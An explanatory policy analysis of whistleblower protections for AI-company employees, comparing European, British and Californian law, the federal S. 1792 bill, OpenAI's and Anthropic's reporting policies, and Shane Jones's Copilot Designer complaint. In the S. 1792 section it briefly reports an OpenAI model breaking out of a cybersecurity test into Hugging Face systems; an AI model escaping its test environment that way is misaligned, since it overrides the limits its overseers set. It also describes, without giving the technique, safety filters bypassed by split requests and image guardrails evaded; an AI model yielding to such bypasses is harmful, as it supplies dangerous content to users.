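The engineer's situation is different at first, because she has found a defect that her company presumably doesn't want and may not know about, and somebody inside can repair it. *Halet* should not be read as letting her skip the internal channel merely because no law forbids the release.

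Her case changes if the company confirms the flaw and decides, as a matter of policy, to accept the risk. The dispute is then about a practice that management has knowingly chosen, and another internal report would add nothing unless it reached someone who could change the policy. This argument extends *Halet*, and the Court did not decide the point. But it is a reason to treat the internal route as exhausted in some cases where the company considered the report and gave careful reasons for dismissing it.

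An employee who relies on *Halet* can more easily justify her choice of channel, but will find it harder to show enough public interest in the information. The Court said that the public interest in confidential information is strongest when it reveals unlawful conduct, weaker when the conduct is lawful but reprehensible, and weaker still when it only contributes to a controversial debate. That interest must also outweigh all the harm from the disclosure, including harm to third parties and the public. An engineer who told a reporter that the company knew about the faulty filter would have a reasonable case. Her case would be weaker if she also published the method for defeating the filter, because the serious harm to the public would count against her.

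Halet won on this balance partly because ordinary readers could easily understand tax returns from well-known companies. The Luxembourg Court of Appeal had thought the returns were of little value because the first leak had already started the debate. The Grand Chamber disagreed, noting that people sometimes have to raise an alarm several times before anyone deals with it. An AI employee may therefore still have something useful to disclose after a former colleague has spoken about the same danger.

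### How predictable the result is

Under the EU's ordinary route, the engineer who reports on 7 September 2026 would have to wait until well after the model's release before going public. In Britain, if she had heard nothing for five weeks, she could have a good claim to protection by 12 October, before the release. But British law sets no fixed deadline, so no lawyer could tell her that 12 October was late enough and 5 October too early.

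The EU's deadline also leaves some room for argument, but an employee can at least use it to work out when going public would definitely be too early. Neither section 43G nor the Guja criteria set such a date. Under both, she has to predict how a tribunal or court will later judge her company's answer, and under the Guja criteria she also has to predict how much the court will think the public needed to know.

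Halet's case shows how unreliable such a prediction can be. The final ruling came more than ten years after he handed over the documents, and two panels of the same court reached opposite results by applying the same criteria to the same facts. The main dispute was whether the public interest in the tax returns outweighed the harm to PwC. A deadline for internal reports would not have settled that question. Organisations that support whistleblowers told the Grand Chamber that requiring information to be "essential, new and previously unknown" would make the law unforeseeable. The Court relaxed that requirement but kept the balancing test. Foegle (2023), in *New Wine in Old Bottles*, argued that the judgment still did not give whistleblowers a safe way to speak.

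The uncertainty is worse for the employee than for the company. A large company can usually wait for a ruling, but she may lose her job before one comes, and fear of that will keep some people quiet even when they would have won.

Flexibility has advantages, though. A tribunal can examine what a company did, so an empty reply does little to help the company. It can also refuse to protect an employee who sends a vague email, waits a few weeks and calls a reporter without checking her claim. The flexible approach is better suited to a release six weeks away, because the time a company may reasonably take can depend on when the danger will begin.

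When an engineer in Britain first emails her results, she can make her position more predictable by asking who will decide what to do about them and by what date. If the company promises an answer by 2 October and misses that date, a tribunal will have the company's own estimate of how long it needed.

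## California's SB 53 and the proposed federal law

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, the engineer could report the faulty filter to the state's Attorney General on the day she found it, without telling her company first. But the law would give her no right to tell a newspaper, even if she heard nothing from the Attorney General or the company for months. Its whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026. A bill before the US Congress, S. 1792, would create a similar system for the whole country.

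### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI, found that in January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds. Other companies have probably met both since.

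The main whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. They protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or the company loses control of it, and any harm from a catastrophic risk.

Nobody yet knows how many people SB 53 covers. LawAI thinks a court could include most employees whose work relates to safety, even those who only keep hackers out, or could limit coverage to the few who work on catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. The law excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers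 in AI*, add that legislators removed protections for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. If a company ignores evaluators' warning, a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from telling even a regulator.

The engineer's job is to test safeguards against biological weapons, so she is probably a covered employee. A colleague in sales who saw her results probably isn't, and would have to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which protects every employee who reports a violation of the law but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

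### The danger she has to show

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that her company has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk from the company's work puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger".

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

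SB 53 combines a low standard of proof with a very high threshold of harm. LawAI calls "reasonable cause to believe" friendly to whistleblowers, but it worries that employees will stay quiet because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk could hurt 51 people or only 49. Several separate accidents that each killed 20 people might not count. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects companies to fight over each of these qualifications in court.

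The engineer's concern fits the definition better than most, because biological weapons are on the list and one attack could injure more than 50 people. But her tests show only that the filter lets requests through. She also needs reason to believe that the model's answers would give expert-level help. SB 53 excludes information that is already public, so a broken filter does not create a catastrophic risk if the model can only repeat a textbook. She should save the model's answers as well as the requests and, if possible, ask a biologist inside the company to judge the answers.

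A violation of SB 53 would be easier to prove. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If her company's framework requires a test against split requests and the company skips that test, she can report the breach without estimating how many people might die. The law also forbids materially false statements about these risks and requires the company to publish a summary of the model's risks before releasing the model. If the company claims in that summary that the filter works, her test results become evidence of a violation.

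### Whom she may tell, and in what order

Section 1107.1 lists four recipients for an employee's report: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't rank them, so an employee can start with any of them or write to all four on the same day. She doesn't have to report internally first or prove that her manager ignored her.

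Some American law sets stricter conditions even for reports to officials. Under section 740 of New York's Labor Law, an employee who wants protection for reporting to a public body must normally make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor first and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She may skip that step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act. This is a real failure condition, but it applies to reports to officials, not to the press. The New York law is broader in other ways. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and protects reports of a danger to even one person.

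SB 53's list of who can receive reports is vague in places. Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, though LawAI reads it as California's. Neither is sure that "federal authority" includes a member of Congress.

Section 1107.1 of SB 53 does not include journalists or the general public among the recipients of protected disclosures, although Luskin describes the law as protecting employees who "warn the public". LawAI found that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger may be imminent. EU law would let an employee go straight to the public in such an emergency.

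Going to the press could also weaken the protection she already has. Suppose the engineer reports to the Attorney General on 7 September, calls a newspaper on 12 October, and loses her job the next day. If she shows that her report to the Attorney General contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". The company might have struggled to find such a reason before she called the newspaper, but it can now cite her breach of confidentiality, which a court might well accept.

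### What a missed monthly update proves

Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. A developer that receives a report must update the employee monthly on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

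The engineer isn't entitled to monthly updates on her email to her manager, because she didn't send it through this process. If she reports the same results through it on 7 September, her first update is due around 7 October, 12 days before the release. The directors might see her report at the end of September. But if the company had shared that quarter's reports with them on 1 September, it could arguably wait until 31 December to share hers, ten weeks after the release.

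If 7 October passes without an update, the statute still gives her no right to publish anything. But the missed update is useful evidence. It is easy to prove and breaches a legal duty, so the company would find it harder to explain away than her impression that people are ignoring her. Section 1107.1 preserves employees' existing right to report violations of its chapter of the Labor Code, so she could add the missed update to her report to the Attorney General. LawAI similarly sees the updates as a way for employees to learn that a response is inadequate and, if necessary, take the matter outside the company.

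A missed update is weak evidence of whether the danger remains, though. Someone may have forgotten to send it while another team was repairing the filter. A company can also comply every month by writing that its investigation is continuing, because the law requires an update on the investigation but not a decision or reasons. If the engineer reads on 7 October that her report is "under review" and that nobody has delayed the release, she has more cause for alarm than if a clerk had missed the date. She should ask through the same channel whether anyone will decide before 19 October.

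Two weaknesses in the process might deter an employee from using it. LawAI expects that companies could often work out who sent an anonymous report, particularly if few employees can use the channel, and nothing explicitly forbids them to try. The law also lets an employee use the channel if she believes her concern in good faith, but protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. An employee with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under section 1107.1 if her employer punished her.

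### What S. 1792 would add

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S. 1792 in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the text of the bill, covers current and former employees and contractors, with no minimum size of company or model. It protects reports on three subjects:

- security failures that could let someone steal an advanced AI system
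- violations of federal law connected with AI
- a company's "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The third has no casualty threshold. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, illustrate why it is needed with an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that current law might not protect an employee who had foreseen the breach and told the government. SB 53 might not have helped the employee either, unless she had reason to think that one such attack could cause a billion dollars of damage or injure more than 50 people.

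Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting anyone who discloses a substantial and specific danger, but under its wording the employee must report a failure to *respond* to the danger. A company could argue that it had not failed to respond to a flaw it learned about that morning, which would in effect bring back a requirement to report internally first. The engineer has a good answer, because her company already knew that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, and a filter that doesn't work is an inadequate response to that danger. A court would also be reluctant to accept the company's argument. The same definition applies to internal reports, so accepting the argument would leave the first person to notice a danger with no protection for telling her own manager.

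The word "appropriately" helps employees whose reports are dismissed with reasons. If the company retests the filter, confirms the flaw and releases the model anyway, it has responded, but the engineer can reasonably believe it has not responded appropriately. She could then take the matter to a regulator, and the bill would protect her even if she turned out to be wrong.

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* calls the range of permitted recipients very broad, which is true of officials but not of the public.

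| Recipient | SB 53, section 1107.1 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, or a colleague able to fix the problem | Yes, if the colleague is also a covered employee | Yes |
| California's Attorney General | Yes, on LawAI's reading | Probably, as a law enforcement agency |
| Federal regulator | Yes | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Yes |
| Journalist or the public | No | No |

A court is unlikely to add journalists to such a list. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper about Boeing's computer controls claimed protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud. The Act protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, and the auditors argued that a newspaper story might alert those officials to the problem. The federal appeals court for the western states, including California, rejected the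 argument because the Act named the recipients and the press was not among them.

Federal government employees have more freedom because their whistleblower law, which also refers to a "substantial and specific danger", does not limit most disclosures to a list of recipients. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that this law could cover an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from overnight flights. Congress could have given AI employees the same freedom by copying the law's approach to recipients as well as its description of the danger.

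S. 1792 offers stronger remedies than SB 53. An employee who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay, and no contract could make her give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration. In California, an employee can also sue, but the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI thinks will not deter companies of this size.

### The bill in Congress

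S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. S. 1792 already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

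In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure is quick, but a single senator can stop it. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties using it to block each other's bills in the last week before the election campaign. Legal 500 still described Grassley's bill as pending on 5 November.

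The defence bill was still a possible route for S. 1792 at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still arguing over what to attach to that bill, especially limits on AI chip exports. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* names Bernie Sanders as the expected chairman of the committee that holds S. 1792. Half of its original sponsors are Democrats, so the change won't necessarily hurt its chances.

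### Whether officials are enough

The best reason to protect only disclosures to officials is that an employee can show them all the evidence. The engineer's evidence includes the trick that defeats the filter. An official can give it to a specialist and ask the company for its own results, while a newspaper would have to leave the trick out and weaken the story, or print it and create a danger. Companies may also be less inclined to hide test results from their own staff if the law doesn't protect employees who go public.

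This reason holds only if the official keeps the evidence safe, and SB 53 makes that less certain than it should be. LawAI found no requirement that the Attorney General's channel be anonymous or confidential. The law does forbid the Attorney General from including in a report trade secrets or anything that would compromise public safety or an employee's confidentiality.

Secrecy is also a reason to withhold only the trick from the public, not the fact that the company knows its filter fails.

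The case for reporting to officials also depends on whether they can act. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Attorney General could therefore believe the engineer's report and still be unable to delay the release.

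Officials may also lack the skill to judge a report. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at leading AI companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded. Every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Employees who choose to answer such a survey may be unusually worried. The result still matters because people who expect no action have little reason to report.

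The lack of expertise is easier to fix. Ganz and Koch say the Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, and they hope SB 53 will force the state to learn how to test what insiders report. But an expert cannot give the office a legal power it lacks, and section 1107.1 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to reply. An authority's inaction can eventually free an employee to go public in the EU and Australia, but it gives her no new right in California.

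S. 1792 would partly make up for this by protecting reports to members of Congress. A legislator can question a company in public without a mandate over AI safety, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in congressional proceedings. The public could therefore learn of a danger without the employee speaking to a reporter, though the member would decide whether and when to reveal it. The engineer would be wise to give the member her findings and keep the method for a specialist agency.

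## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting policies promise

American law so far leaves an AI employee who talks to the press largely dependent on her employer's tolerance, so the employer's policy matters. OpenAI published a policy on handling employees' concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic published one in December 2025. Neither company defines when an internal report has failed, but each describes what it will do with a report, and therefore how the process should work.

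### OpenAI's two tracks

On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced its first policy with the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. The new policy distinguishes misconduct, which is mainly conduct that breaks the law or company policy, from an "AI Safety Concern", which is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

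| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No time stated |
| Who handles the report | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The Compliance team, with subject-matter experts |
| What they do | Gather documents, interview people and try to determine whether someone broke the law or a policy | Review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation |
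| Progress update | Within 30 days of the report, unless there are extenuating circumstances | No time stated |

The policy lists insufficient protection against known misuse as a safety concern, so the engineer's faulty filter would count as one. If she worked at OpenAI and reported it on 7 September, the company would not have promised her a reply by any particular date. By contrast, if she reported misconduct that day, she should receive an acknowledgement by 9 September and an update by 7 October.

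Sometimes the right track is unclear. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, as a safety concern. But it treats an *intentional* violation of a safety policy, or a violation of the law, as misconduct. If someone skipped a test that the framework required, the track could depend on whether they did so intentionally, which the engineer can't know without an investigation. She should say in her report that the skipped test may involve misconduct. OpenAI invites people to report even when they are unsure.

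AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the old one. AIWI praises the new time limits, but the policy mentions them only when describing misconduct, so an employee with a safety concern cannot count on them. AIWI also notes that the policy omits the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may send them anyway.

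### A refusal that counts as success

In a safety review, Compliance tries to establish only whether "the right decision makers" have made or are making the decision, and whether they have enough information. It can take the issue to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also end the review if it concludes that the appropriate people are already dealing with a business or policy decision.

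If Compliance finds that the launch team read the engineer's results, consulted a biosecurity expert, and chose to release the model on schedule and repair the filter two months later, the review has worked as OpenAI designed it. Nobody has broken a promise to the engineer, even if she is right that the filter is dangerous. OpenAI's safety track can detect when staff didn't follow procedure, but it isn't designed to detect when a decision that followed procedure has a bad outcome. The company asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it involved good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, the company says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

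There is a good case for this design, because compliance staff probably cannot judge a filter but can find out who has seen the test results. On the eve of the Challenger launch, asking who knew about the engineers' objections would have revealed that no one had told NASA's shuttle programme manager, but it would not have exposed Thiokol's bad decision.

The design has two weaknesses even as a check on procedure. Compliance can close a review because the right people are making a decision, and the policy does not require it to look again after they decide. OpenAI also does not promise written reasons. Compliance communicates outcomes "to the extent appropriate", so the engineer might learn that the review had ended but not whether anyone had tried her method on the filter. She could not then tell whether a refusal had been careful.

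The earlier version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), was worse in this respect. It referred concerns about launches and other business choices to the teams responsible for them, so the engineer's complaint could have gone straight to the people who had set the release date. OpenAI also asked employees not to investigate on their own, which is hard to reconcile with the European Court of Human Rights' view that whistleblowers should check their information as far as they can. The 2026 version omits this request.

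### What OpenAI permits outside the company

OpenAI's policy is much clearer about external reports. Staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith. Possible recipients include Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. The promise not to retaliate is broader than SB 53's protection because it covers contractors and has no 50-casualty threshold.

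AIWI doubts that employees could enforce the policy. It contains no binding language giving them rights beyond those in law, and American technology companies usually state in their contracts that they can fire staff at will.

The policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as an example of misconduct, and makes no general exception for an employee whose internal report has failed. If the engineer called a reporter on 12 October, OpenAI could treat the call as misconduct and open a formal investigation, though it had not promised one into the filter. On the web page that introduces the policy, OpenAI (2026) says its confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as the reason.

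OpenAI described its position more generously in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute. Asked whether it protected people who went to regulators, journalists or campaign groups after internal channels had failed, it answered "Full", but its note mentioned only government agencies. In another answer, it acknowledged having confidentiality clauses "that could impact some forms of public disclosure".

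OpenAI's 2026 policy discusses lawful public disclosure only in its appendix on the European Union. According to the appendix, the law may protect someone who goes public after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority" without getting appropriate action in time. Article 15 of the EU Directive is stricter, because its ordinary route always requires a report to an authority. OpenAI's "and/or" matches the Commission's 2018 draft rather than the law the EU adopted.

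An employee in Dublin who trusted the appendix could wait three months for OpenAI to act, call a newspaper, and then learn that the Directive did not protect her. She could argue that her employer had misled her, but the appendix only describes what the law "may" protect and adds no promise. It also understates her rights, because it mentions only retaliation and the loss of evidence, while Article 15 lets her go public if an authority has a low prospect of dealing with the breach for any reason particular to the case.

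### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published policy applies only to suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not published. In the original version, employees could report anonymously through an outside provider, NAVEX. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concerned the officer.

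Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and posted the revision in March. According to Anthropic (2026), the revised policy has more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. By asking informally, the engineer might learn that a second filter existed without having to accuse anyone.

The main promises also appear in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Staff can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and document its findings.

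The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the investigators did not substantiate. This is probably the policy's best feature, because directors still learn of rejected reports. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may notify the public.

The promises are less helpful to an employee who has six weeks before a release. "Promptly" sets no specific deadline, and the next quarterly update may come after the release. The scaling policy describes no way to appeal a finding that a report was unsubstantiated, and no route to a regulator or the press. It does prevent non-disparagement agreements from stopping staff who want to raise safety concerns publicly, but that promise does not free the engineer to reveal her test results.

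The Responsible Scaling Officer may also have a conflict of interest, because the officer approves releases, interprets the scaling policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it. If the engineer complained about a release the officer had approved, it is unclear whether that would count as a complaint about the officer's conduct, which would have to reach a board member. She would be safer writing to the other executive.

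### What the 2026 rewrite left to report

This channel is for breaches of the scaling policy, so whenever Anthropic changes that policy, it also changes what employees can report through the channel. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version recommends safety standards for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

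Anthropic justifies the change as a response to competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The change also affects employees who report concerns. Under the earlier versions, an engineer could have reported a release as a breach if the model had crossed a danger threshold without the required safeguards. Under the new version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If they consider the engineer's evidence and accept the risk, her disagreement alone does not show that they have broken the policy.

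The rewrite also gave Anthropic new duties. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it stops using a protection described in a report, it must track the change and, if the change is noteworthy, disclose it. When Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already pose, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. An employee could prove a breach of these duties from documents, without showing that a model was unsafe.

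So the rewrite made Anthropic's channel more like OpenAI's safety track. Employees can report a missing approval or a misleading risk report more easily than a bad decision. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Protection against biological weapons is a partial exception, because Anthropic plans to keep its filters there at least as robust as the ones it first introduced. If the engineer showed that the original filter caught split requests and the new one did not, she could argue that the company had broken its policy. Her claim would be much weaker if both filters missed them, although the danger to the public would be the same.

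Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people who can spot some breaches. Anthropic used to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of those staff receive versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic may have good security reasons for this, but an employee can't report that a redaction is misleading if she doesn't know what it conceals.

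### What other companies publish

In January 2026, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. Google had pointed the Future of Life Institute to its public code of conduct and mentioned several internal policies. xAI told the institute that its unpublished policy covered violations of law, but selected none of the broader safety concerns the institute listed, so an engineer there might need to identify a broken law before the policy applied to her. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. AIWI's founder told Transformer that an AI company he would not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get the policies published.

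AIWI rates companies on transparency, not on the quality of their channels. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its policy and Level 2 by publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists no AI company at Level 2. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and have it reviewed, but had not said whether it would release the results when it published the policy. Companies elsewhere commonly publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

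The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) rates the content of companies' policies. One criterion is whether a policy protects responsible disclosure to the media if internal and regulatory channels have failed, or if the danger is imminent or manifest. This closely resembles the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter. Three of the eight companies received full marks on this criterion and the other five received none.

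Those marks suggest that some companies have accepted the principle, but they are hard to verify. OpenAI was the only major AI company with a published whistleblowing policy at the time, and that policy protected reports to government agencies but did not mention journalists. The marks therefore probably depend at least partly on the companies' survey answers or on documents outsiders cannot read.

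### How internal channels perform

Since AI companies publish no regular figures on outcomes, the evidence comes from other industries. In the largest study, the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to AIWI's summary, more reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines and with fewer and less costly major lawsuits. So a company with many reports is not necessarily badly run.

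The study does not show that the reports prevented the fines. A well-used channel may catch problems early, or well-managed companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The result also concerns the number of reports, not how well companies answered them. Fines and lawsuits are a poor measure of AI safety because a dangerous release may be legal.

A survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software, supports the same conclusion. A third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct said they had uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. These are the companies' own estimates, and they again measure financial loss rather than danger.

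Some evidence suggests that most whistleblowers who go outside their organisation have tried to report internally first. In 2021, about three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the SEC had first tried to resolve the matter within their organisation. James Ball, a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, writes in Transformer that almost all of those he has worked with had tried and failed to use an official channel before approaching the media or legislators. Neither group includes people whose employers fixed the problem.

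The figures on retaliation are more worrying. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. Some of this is expected, since most people report internally first. If the 75% and the 95% described the same group, those who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. The two figures describe different groups, so this is only a rough indication. Part of any difference may also arise because an employer can punish only someone it can identify, and a confidential report to an agency can conceal the employee's identity.

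The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. That advice goes too far for the engineer, because she needs her company to repair the filter. But the figures are another reason for her to write to an authority on the same day.

Even learning about a channel may be risky. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. An employee who expects this may avoid the training and never learn how the anonymous line works. The company may then wrongly conclude from the lack of reports that employees have no concerns.

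### Terms that would make failure checkable

A policy would need a deadline for a substantive answer, not just for an acknowledgement. The strongest option in the Future of Life Institute's survey was an acknowledgement within seven days, updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90, with a right to go to the board and to regulators or other outsiders if the company missed a deadline. Google DeepMind apparently said its policy offered all of this, while OpenAI, which answered before revising its policy in 2026, said it had no specific timelines.

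Ninety days is too long when the release is six weeks away. A better rule would require an answer within a fixed period, such as the 30 days in William Saunders's example, or a set time before the release, whichever came first. The company would have only to answer the employee, not to agree with her, and a prompt answer need not delay the launch. This addresses an objection companies might raise, that the rule would let any employee delay a launch.

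The answer should give written reasons and identify who made the decision, which of the engineer's tests they examined, whether they confirmed the flaw and what risk they accepted. OpenAI's hotline already allows the company to write to anonymous reporters, so they should get reasons too. The company could withhold dangerous details if it said it was doing so. Written reasons would also make it harder for the company to give one explanation to the employee and another to a court.

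When the company and the employee disagree about the technical evidence, they need an independent review. A company could send the disputed safety concern, under a duty of confidentiality, to reviewers like those Anthropic seeks for outside review of its risk reports. Those reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations do this kind of work yet, so a company might have to reserve independent review for the most serious concerns.

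The employee also needs a right of appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. At OpenAI, the board's safety committee may hear a concern if Compliance passes it on, but AIWI found no way for a dissatisfied employee to take it to the committee herself. The appeal needs its own deadline, or the company could use the process to postpone an answer until after the release.

A policy with these terms might require the company to give the engineer written reasons by 28 September and a decision on her appeal, informed by an independent review, by 12 October. If the company missed either deadline, she could prove it by checking the dates against the policy. If it met both and the reviewer found its reasons sound, she would have little basis for claiming the process had failed, even if she still feared the release. The policy would also have to specify what happens if the reviewer agrees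 with her and the company releases the model anyway.

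## AI employees who went public, 2024 to 2026

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, left an unusually complete record of what he tried before and after going public. In March 2024 he told a committee of Microsoft's board that Copilot Designer, the company's AI image generator, was unsafe, and he attached his earlier letters. The letters include the date of each attempt, though the account is mostly his own. The AI employees who spoke out in 2026 left much less evidence of what they had tried first. Most of them shared opinions, which employees can do publicly without an internal report having failed.

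### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer ran on DALL·E 3, an image model made by OpenAI. Jones tested both on his own initiative and found a way past some of the guardrails against harmful images. He later found that Copilot Designer added harmful content to images even when the request was innocent. When he typed "car accident", it produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. The dates come from his letter to the board committee, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024).

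| Date | What Jones did | What happened next, by his account |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2023 | Reported the flaw to Microsoft | Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI himself, and he did |
| 14 December 2023 | Published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3 | His manager said the legal department demanded that he delete it, and he did |
| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to two US senators, a US representative and Washington State's attorney general | He met staff of the Senate's commerce committee |
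| 14 February 2024 | Called for the temporary withdrawal of Copilot Designer in a post inside Microsoft | The post received over 70,000 views, but the product stayed available |
| 6 March 2024 | Wrote to the board committee and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and spoke to the press | Microsoft and the FTC replied through the press |

Microsoft had good reason to send Jones to OpenAI about a flaw in OpenAI's model, but it was still responsible for its own product, Copilot Designer. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of Copilot Designer's problems (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). OpenAI could therefore have handled his report properly without making Copilot Designer any safer.

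Jones published his LinkedIn letter only about two weeks after he found the flaw. He wrote that nobody had fixed it, so the only kind of failure he could point to was an unresolved concern, and the companies disputed even that. OpenAI told the news site GeekWire in January that it had investigated his report when it arrived on 1 December and that his technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said the same about its own image tools. If Jones had waited a little longer and pressed for an answer, he might have heard this directly and been able to challenge it. But his letter probably did little harm, because it didn't explain the technique and any customer could already test DALL·E 3.

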